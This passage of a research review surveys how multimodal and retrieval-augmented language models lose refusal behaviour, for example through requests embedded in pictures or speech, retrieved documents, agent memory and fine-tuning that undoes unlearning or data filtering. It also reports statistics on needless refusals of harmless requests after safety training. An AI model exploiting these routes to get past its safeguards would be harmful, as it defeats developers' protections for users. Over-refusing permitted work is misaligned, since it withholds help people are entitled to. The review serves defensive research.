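The representation-shift explanation is that a picture moves the model's activations away from the region that triggers refusal. The missing-data explanation is that developers trained the model to refuse harmful text but gave it few harmful pictures to learn from. Both could be true, because missing data could cause the shift. The diluted-intent explanation, by contrast, is that the model detects less harm in a request when it is presented as a picture.

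To test the missing-data account, developers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, one with text alone and the other with a mixture of text and pictures. If the gap disappeared only in the second copy, missing data would be the likely cause. The evidence so far is mixed. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the range of harms in the training data mattered much more than whether the data included pictures. This suggests that the training data may lack examples of certain harms rather than certain types of input.

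Diluted intent would be easier to test. A researcher could have the model describe the pictured request in words, then submit that description as a written request. If the model refuses it, the model had extracted the harmful content from the picture, so dilution is a poor explanation. If the model answers it, the model may have missed the harmful meaning when reading the picture.

One existing result counts against dilution. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) added a warning to each prompt that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. In LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons before answering, the warning cut attack success from 55.6% to zero for written requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the harmful instruction was in the picture. The model didn't need to infer the harm in either case, because the warning stated it. However, the written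 requests came without a picture, and the model doesn't use its visual reasoning mode without one, so the two conditions differed in more than where the instruction appeared.

### Spoken requests

The evidence of a general gap is weaker for speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models still refused most explicitly harmful requests when the requests came as audio instead of text, and the Gemini models refused even more of them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only modest differences in the toxicity of replies to audio and text. Phi-4's replies were more toxic for audio and Qwen2's for text.

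Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the source of these refusals in five audio models. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing from the scores $z_t$ of its possible first words:

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in A} e^{z_t}$$

$R$ contains typical first words of refusals, and $A$ contains typical first words of answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered $G$ by 7.10, while ablating the corresponding direction in the connector lowered it by 0.013. A direction computed from text had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech. A direction computed from speech had 73% as much effect on text requests as one computed from text.

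Refusal of spoken requests therefore seems to depend mostly on the inherited language model. But every recording was a synthetic voice reading a written prompt, so the model may have recovered the text internally and refused that. Part of the effect came from the wording of the harmless prompts used for comparison. With more naturally worded prompts, the drop at layer 16 was only 1.79, though this was still far larger than the drop at layer 8.

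Ablation didn't always change what the models wrote, either. It lowered $G$ by similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and 0% in DeSTA2.5. A direction can thus strongly affect the first word without controlling the whole answer.

Recordings also carry information that a transcript leaves out. *VoxSafeBench* found that models responded safely much less often when they had to hear the relevant cue than when it appeared in writing. In a privacy test, GPT-4o-Audio detected people talking in the background in 57.5% of cases but acted on this in only 8.3%, while Gemini-3-Pro did both more than 90% of the time.

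Tone of voice may also affect whether a model refuses. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that activations in Qwen2-Audio pointed towards refusal for neutral speech and away from it for emotional speech. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test, since the unusual sound could have affected the model in other ways.

### Facts unlearned in one form

Unlearning raises a related problem, because a model that no longer gives facts about a person when asked by name might still give them when shown a picture. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) introduced UnLOK-VQA, an early test of deletion in models that read pictures. They edited LLaVA-1.5 to remove its answers to questions about particular pictures, then tried to extract the answers with altered questions and pictures. They succeeded 39% of the time by changing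 the text, 32% by changing the picture and 45.5% by changing both. The best defence, which removes the answer from the model's internal states, reduced the success rate of the combined attack to 15.7%. However, each deletion used a picture and a question together, so the test doesn't show whether unlearning from text alone carries over to pictures.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* with facts about 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and films. Each question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They made Qwen3-VL-8B unlearn the facts from text alone or from text with pictures, and the test used different pictures from the unlearning. The table shows the model's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget.

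| Method | Text unlearning, text questions | Text unlearning, picture questions | Picture unlearning, picture questions | Picture unlearning, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

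After NPO on text, the model lost 41% of its original accuracy on text questions but only 14% on picture questions. This is rerouting, because a picture of a singer doesn't show where she was born, so the model still has to recall her birthplace to answer correctly.

Even that 14% may not be targeted forgetting. Unlearning on text with NPO lowered accuracy on picture questions by 11.6 points for the facts to forget and by 11.9 points for facts about other subjects that the model was meant to keep. Gradient ascent and direct preference optimisation also lowered accuracy more for the facts to keep, and training the model to say "I don't know" lowered it almost as much for those facts (9.1 points) as for the facts to forget (10.0 points). Unlearning on pictures carried over to text more selectively. With NPO, accuracy on text questions fell by 22.2 points for the facts to forget and 12.5 points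 for those to keep.

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such gaps begin when a model learns the facts. They trained Gemma 3 to name 100 invented people from either descriptions or pictures, and it was always worse at naming them from the form it hadn't been trained on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, were more accurate in both forms but didn't carry over a larger share of what they had learned. When the researchers replaced the names with wrong ones, as a simple form of unlearning, the change also carried over only partly.

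Balaji and colleagues found the opposite pattern for harmful requests. Unlearning harmful answers from text brought attack success on pictures of written requests below 5% in all three models, but after unlearning from pictures, 13.9% of LLaVA's replies to harmful written requests were still unsafe. These results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because Balaji and colleagues also trained the models to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests. A general tendency to refuse may carry over to pictures more easily than the loss of particular facts.

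That habit was less reliable on a more varied set of pictures containing text, where a safety classifier rated 16% to 39% of the replies unsafe. Balaji and colleagues also report that 58% to 69% of harmful behaviours returned, but that figure counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase, including incoherent ones.

An edit's effect can depend on one particular picture. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an edit that reduced leakage of private facts from 50.3% to 7.4% when the input included the person's own picture. With someone else's picture, leakage fell only from 22.5% to 19.0%, so the edited model leaked more with the wrong picture than with the right one. The paper treats this precision as an advantage, but it also means that the edit left other pathways to the facts open.

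### Repairs and needless refusals

The simplest fix is to train the model to refuse harmful pictures as well, but it may then refuse harmless ones. Yousaf and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals in LLaVA-CoT using harmless requests that contain a sensitive-looking word or image, such as a photograph of a basketball game with an instruction to shoot.

| Safety training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
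|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Self-guided | 1.7% | 55.9% |

VLGuard nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the model then refused almost every harmless request in the test. Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align train the model on reasoning written by a different model, which may refuse more readily. Yousaf and colleagues propose a self-guided method, in which the model writes its own training examples with separate guidance for the reasoning and the answer. This method had the lowest rate of needless refusals among the four repairs, but that rate was still 25 percentage points higher than before training.

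Zhang and colleagues instead train the model to move harmful requests with pictures just past the refusal threshold. If $\delta$ is the distance past the threshold, they minimise the average of

$$\lambda_1 \log(1+e^{-\delta}) + \lambda_2 \max(0,\delta)^2$$

The first term penalises requests that fall short, and the second those that go too far. Another penalty keeps the activations for harmless requests close to their original values. With 200 training pairs, the four open models refused 99.8% of harmful test requests on average, and their scores on two general tests fell by 1.1% and 1.6%. But as Yousaf and colleagues point out, standard ability tests largely miss needless refusals, so these small losses don't show that the models still answer harmless requests that look sensitive.

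Zeng and colleagues use a probe to choose safer words as the model writes, without changing its weights. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate of attacks using text in pictures fell from 35.2% to 1.8%, and refusals of safe requests fell from 21.3% to 15.4%. However, they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the method could also change how the model phrases a refusal, so the count may have missed some. The model's score on a general test fell from 57.5 to 52.2.

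Balaji and colleagues' repair trains only the parts of the language model that most affect the other kind of input. When applied after unlearning from text, it left no unsafe replies to the more varied pictures in any of the three models. But 47% of LLaVA's replies contained no refusal phrase, so many of them may have been harmless only because they were incoherent.

Audio models also refuse requests needlessly. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), adding a general safety instruction usually makes them refuse harmless spoken requests more often, although it had little effect on one model, MiMo-Audio.

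## Studies of systems with retrieval, tools and memory

A picture or a recording usually gives a model another way to reach information already in its weights. Search engines, document collections and saved notes can also supply information missing from the weights (resupply). They can make a model less likely to refuse even when they contain nothing harmful. Developers need to distinguish these two effects because filtering out dangerous documents addresses only resupply.

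### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning can't control what a model produces if the model can learn from its prompt. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $x$ a request that depends on the forbidden knowledge. Their claim is that for some added text $p$,

$$\hat M(p, x) \approx M(x)$$

Shumailov and colleagues say a user can restore a removed concept even after exact unlearning, where the model behaves as if the developer had retrained it without the unwanted data. In their example, a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, and a user restores it by defining a tiger as a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", which the model needs to reason about zebras. They expect the same conflict between teaching a model school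 chemistry and keeping it from working out how to make a bomb. They conclude that developers also need filters, though they accept that filters have limits.

The paper reports no experiments. Its argument assumes that the remaining knowledge is enough to rebuild the forbidden part, and that the model is good enough at learning from descriptions to do it. Shumailov and colleagues concede that descriptions alone aren't enough for some tasks. The argument also assumes that someone supplies the text $p$. A user who can define a tiger already knows what a tiger is, and so gains only the model's reasoning about it. That reasoning may be very useful in chemistry, but it adds very little if the text already contains the full answer.

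Retrieval weakens this last objection, because the software finds the text and the user only has to ask. But the user could find the same page with an ordinary search engine, so the added danger comes from the model's help in locating, combining and explaining the material.

### Supplying facts and supplying skill

A model given written instructions can't always follow them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained copies of three models to stop revealing it. They then gave these copies programming problems that called for the algorithm, with varying amounts of help. The copies could run code and revise failed attempts. The table shows how often they succeeded.

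| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Descriptions helped a lot, but even with every step written out, each model failed on more than a quarter of its attempts, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on more than half. No model succeeded more than 19% of the time on Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once. The original Qwen3-4B-Instruct never succeeded on it with the same description, so unlearning can't be the only reason for the failures. Laboratory work could be even harder to teach in writing, since it also takes practical skill.

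The descriptions may also have helped the models recover an algorithm that unlearning had hidden but not removed. The recovery would then be partly rerouting, and distinguishing that from resupply would require testing a model that had never been trained on the algorithm.

Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to use facts given in its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, then tested them on questions about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. In Gemma 2B, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. The model unlearned with RMU scored below 0.05 out of 1, and in one case it only repeated a meaningless syllable.

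So supplying the fact in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues describe, doesn't always restore the model's use of it, but these methods seem to prevent this by damaging the model's ability to handle the topic. Peng and colleagues treat that damage as a defect, because people may legitimately want help with their own records or with a book they have supplied. They added a training term that keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original's whenever the prompt contains the fact. The term raised RMU's score to 0.99 in Gemma 2B and 0.97 in Qwen3-8B. Across the methods they repaired, scores on the same questions without the fact changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. If the unlearned material were a dangerous procedure, the same repair would let the model work with it again when a prompt supplied it, which the developer wanted to prevent.

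In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to zero, and putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it only to 0.01. This is weak evidence that resupplying forgotten material in the prompt fails to restore performance, because the examples may not have contained the answers to the test questions and the model was already badly damaged.

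### The same model with and without documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems add retrieved passages to a model's prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to rate the answers. Retrieval greatly increased the share of unsafe answers in eight of the models. In Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

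They then used two classifiers to check whether the paragraphs themselves contained a harmful answer. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets did, and most of those were about malware. The table groups the unsafe answers by the kind of paragraph retrieved.

| Model | No retrieval | Paragraphs judged safe | Paragraphs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
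| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs have the larger effect but are rare, so they account for only about 1.3 points of the 8.9-point rise in Llama 3 8B's rate. If they had raised the rate no more than safe ones did, it would have been 7.9% overall instead of 9.2%. This estimate assumes the questions that retrieve unsafe paragraphs are otherwise like the rest, but a model may answer questions about malware more readily anyway.

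The "safe" column still mixes the two effects. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as unsafe only when both classifiers agreed, so some harmful paragraphs were probably labeled safe. A harmless paragraph can also supply useful material. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details that were not in the documents, although it was instructed to use only the documents. Those cases are rerouting, because the details were already in the weights and the documents only made the model more likely to use them.

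Gemma 7B's apparent resistance to retrieval probably reflects poor reading. It refused 22% of harmless questions even when the retrieved text contained the answer.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave models a choice about whether to search. They compared models without retrieval, agents that could search Wikipedia and agents that could search the web. These are the refusal rates on one of their two sets of harmful requests:

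| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines as retrieval access broadens. These figures support a decline when models gain any retrieval, but moving from Wikipedia to the web made little difference except in GPT-4o mini, and each rate has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 12 points. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering restored much of the lost safety in three models and none in the other two.

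In a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and adding more documents or improving the search changed little. One explanation Yu and colleagues offer is that a model with a search tool treats the request as a job of gathering and summarising information. Their agents' prompts also ask for that, so the instructions alone could have reduced refusals. Running the same agents with a search tool that always returns an empty page would test this. Yu and colleagues report similar or stronger declines in agents that can also run code and manage files.

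### Documents that contain the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effects more carefully by choosing which documents the models received. They used a language model to help write 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They then gave five open models no document, the article with the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated articles. A second language model checked that the articles on the same topic didn't answer the question. The table shows how often the models' replies contained the specific harmful content.

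| Model | No document | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Supplying the answer raised these rates by 31 to 67 points. All five models thus passed on much of what they had just read, despite their safety training. The largest increases in answers judged harmful were mostly on technical subjects such as explosives, drugs, and radiological and chemical weapons. The test had only five questions about biological weapons, too few to say much about that subject.

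The table can't fully measure weakened refusal because it counts only content that matches a reference answer, so a model that describes a different harmful method scores zero. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore also had three safety classifiers judge the replies by majority vote. With articles on the same topic, Qwen gave harmful replies clearly more often than it did without documents, and Phi-4 did so slightly more often. The other three models gave them about as often or less often.

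For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given articles on the same topic, it noted that they didn't contain the answer but answered anyway. It also noted the missing answer when the articles were unrelated, but then stopped without giving one.

Long prompts alone don't seem to weaken refusal, since models gave the fewest harmful replies when the prompt contained unrelated articles. But these models had instructions to answer only from the documents, and many declined because the documents lacked the information. That kind of refusal disappears as soon as a search finds the right page, so it is poor evidence of a working safeguard.

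Harmless documents had a broader effect in An and colleagues' study. Some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained partial answers, which the stricter check here would have excluded. The two studies also used different models and questions, which could explain the difference too.

### Filtering what an agent finds

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing harmful pages makes search agents much safer, as it should if those pages are the main problem. Their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They first measured how often four models gave harmful answers to 313 requests when used alone, with automatic retrieval, and as agents that could decide whether to search.

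| Model | Alone | Automatic retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Automatic retrieval made every model more harmful, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was no more harmful as an agent than on its own. Training the 7-billion-parameter agent to get better at answering ordinary questions raised its rate of harmful responses from 27.3% to 36.3%. After this training, blocking unsafe search queries lowered the rate only to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. Most of the harm therefore came from the agent's own knowledge, from its use of harmless pages, or from pages the filter missed. Filtering might help more on the open web, which has more dangerous material than Wikipedia.

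Training the agent itself worked much better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers to harmless questions, for safe and helpful replies to harmful ones, and for safe search queries. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.2%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. The agent searched on 4.9% of the harmful requests, down from 68.6%, so much of the improvement may have come from searching less often. The same training was less effective on the 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15% of these requests and to 49% of a set of requests written to get around safeguards.

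Zhan and colleagues also found that agents gave more harmful answers when they had searched, especially when their search queries were unsafe. This correlation can't show that searching caused the harm, because an agent already willing to help is also more likely to search.

### Memory of harmless tasks

Some agents keep notes on finished tasks and retrieve the relevant ones later. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled such memories with notes on harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks without changing the models' weights. All seven models completed more of the harmful tasks with the memory than without it, on two tests of web tasks and one of household tasks.

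To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, they removed the notes and expanded the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks in the BrowserART test that the agents carried out.

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
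| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control makes length an unlikely cause. The notes contained no requests for harm, so the result is good evidence that ordinary experience can make an agent more willing to act. However, some of the increase has a different cause. Zhao and colleagues inspected household tasks that had changed from safe to unsafe and attributed 18% to 39% of these changes, depending on the model, mainly to notes that corrected the format of the agent's output. On BrowserART, the share was at most 17%. In these cases, the agents may have been willing all along but unable to complete the task without the notes.

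Retrieving more notes at a time made agents less safe, and the effect persisted as the memory grew. A saved note can influence many later tasks, unlike a document pasted into a conversation, which affects only that conversation. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless tasks more often.

### Retrieval as the suppressing layer

Retrieval can also keep information hidden. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the provider adds an entry to the document collection for each fact or concept that the model should appear to forget. One part of the entry describes the topic, so that the search will find the entry, and the other instructs the model to keep the topic confidential. The method requires no access to the weights, so it works with closed models such as GPT-4o.

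The method also leaves the knowledge in the model. Wang and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through the retrieval system. Anyone who can query it directly can use the original model without retraining it or searching for a bypass. The method is therefore unsuitable for open-weight models.

The layer can fail even while it is running, because the search must find the right entry and the model must then follow it. If the search finds the right entry 95% of the time, and the model follows that entry 95% of the time, the protection fails for about 10% of questions. A user who keeps rewording a question may find one of those failures.

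An indirect question is especially likely to be missed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, give the example of a question about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", which never names the author. Their system, CURE, lets the model write a draft and then uses both the question and the draft to search a list of forbidden facts. A small added network, the corrector, compares the draft with the facts it finds. It rewrites the draft if

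$$\sigma(z_{\text{leak}} - z_{\text{no leak}}) > \tau$$

where the two $z$ values are the scores for "leakage" and "no leakage", $\sigma$ converts their difference into a probability, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold.

On indirect questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, CURE reduced leakage by 69.2% relative to the original model. RMU reduced it by 6.7%, and ECO, a filter that classifies questions, by 11.2%. Checking the draft clearly helps, but almost a third of the original leakage remained with CURE. CURE's search also ranks facts by the words they share with the question and draft, so it might miss the relevant facts when the draft is in another language.

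Unlike an unlearned model, CURE needs a stored copy of everything it must suppress. This may be acceptable for a company's private records if the company guards them well. For weapons research, the copy would itself be dangerous, because anyone who stole it would have the information without needing the model.

### Screening in deployed products

These experiments don't measure the protections of a finished commercial product. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. An and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did test some, but with retrieval software they had set up themselves. A provider may also screen the user's request, the search query, the retrieved pages, other tools' results and the final answer. To judge how well these screens work, outsiders rely heavily on laboratories' system cards, which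 describe a model's tests and safeguards, and on separate safeguard reports.

Such a document can show which channels a company says it screens and how its screens performed on particular tests. A high detection rate for harmful pages doesn't mean that the product gives few harmful answers. In An and colleagues' data for Llama 3 8B, replacing 95% of the unsafe sets of paragraphs with safe ones would have lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 8.0%, on the same assumption as before. The remaining unsafe answers would follow pages that the screen had correctly passed as harmless.

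A more useful report would give the whole product's rate of harmful answers with retrieval turned off, with harmless pages on the topic, and with pages that contain the answer. It would include results from the same tests after the agent had built up a memory of ordinary work, and give the rate of needless refusals in every test. The results would apply only to the version tested. A business that connects the same model to its own documents may not have the provider's filters for retrieved pages, so it would need to repeat the tests.

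## Trials of interventions meant to cover every route

Most of the repairs described so far close one route at a time. A developer can also try to cover every route at once, either by keeping a model from learning the unwanted material or by checking each answer before the user sees it.

### Leaks that add up and checks that multiply

Suppose a concept can reach the output by three routes, any one of which is enough, and a developer's edit to each route fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one route leaks is

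$$1-(1-0.05)^3 = 14.3\%$$

Now suppose that every answer must pass three independent checks, each of which misses 5% of harmful answers. The chance that a harmful answer passes all three is

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$$

The parts are equally reliable in both arrangements, yet the first fails more than 1,100 times as often as the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of the second calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates $m_i$ to get $\prod_i m_i$. It adds that this product needs correcting wherever the layers don't fail independently.

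### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. A more careful version sent those documents to a small classifier and dropped only the ones the classifier flagged as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

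They also had to change the test, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, well above chance. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models performed at chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

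The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on them, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. This is good evidence that the filtered models had little knowledge to restore, because harmless text can restore access to stored knowledge but can't supply facts the model never learned.

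Models trained on filtered data could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and these models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly ranks data filtering among the most durable defences for open models but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

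Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 in computing, so resistance to a run of that length may not be a high barrier. Suitable training text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

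Maiwald and colleagues ran their own trial on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model, so the filter gave little protection against someone who had the missing data.

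### Finer filters and active suppression

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Biology scores fell slightly.

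The 7,000-fold figure measures what the model failed to learn in pretraining, and is a poor guide to how long it would take to teach the model that material afterwards. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to bring it level with the unfiltered model as for a model unlearned with RMU, the method that redirects activations. For a model trained with document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many.

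The model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had simply learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

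*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added gradient ascent to document filtering, taking one ascent step on some of the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table compares models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns show how much each method raised the loss relative to an unfiltered model, and the last shows how much medical text was needed to return the model's loss on medical text to the unfiltered model's level.

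| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged medical answers the most before fine-tuning, but the model recovered almost as fast as one with filtering alone. Recovery from DETER required 20 times as much text as recovery from filtering, and DETER did less damage to biology performance than RMU or token filtering. Still, the text required was 2.09 million tokens, only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

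The document-filtered model here recovered after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million. Their models were larger and their forbidden subject was narrower, but how recovery was measured probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which wouldn't be enough to answer questions about obscure facts.

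### A dispute about why filtering resists fine-tuning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information may not explain the resistance. A network's weights can take many equivalent forms that give identical outputs but respond differently to further training. They briefly fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' released models on biology questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form before fine-tuning, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

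They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers account for the form of the weights. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from a short attack with three runs per condition. Accuracy on training questions also partly reflects memorisation. On withheld questions, rewriting the filtered model's weights raised its score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The comparison that closes the gap also uses a faster form of the filtered model but the original form of the unfiltered one, while an attacker could choose the fastest form of each.

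Rosati and colleagues' theoretical point is more secure. Setting the weights of a network's last layer to zero makes the output the same for every input, so it carries no information about any concept. But any useful features that the lower layers compute are still there, and in the example they construct, a single training step reconnects them. The data processing inequality applies only to a fixed network, so it sets no minimum on how long an attacker would need to retrain one.

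### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser setting would flag fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through. Localisation tries to avoid this choice. The developer trains on all the data but confines the unwanted knowledge to a few weights, in effect creating a bottleneck the network wouldn't otherwise have, and then deletes those weights.

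*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of directing what a model learns about a topic into units that can later be deleted. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, it directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small set of hidden units in eight layers. After those units were deleted and the model was retrained on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

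Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, divides the training text into three groups. Text labelled as unwanted can update only the removable weights. For text labelled as safe, the method switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. As the removable weights specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also mainly updates those weights, which makes the method tolerant of labelling errors.

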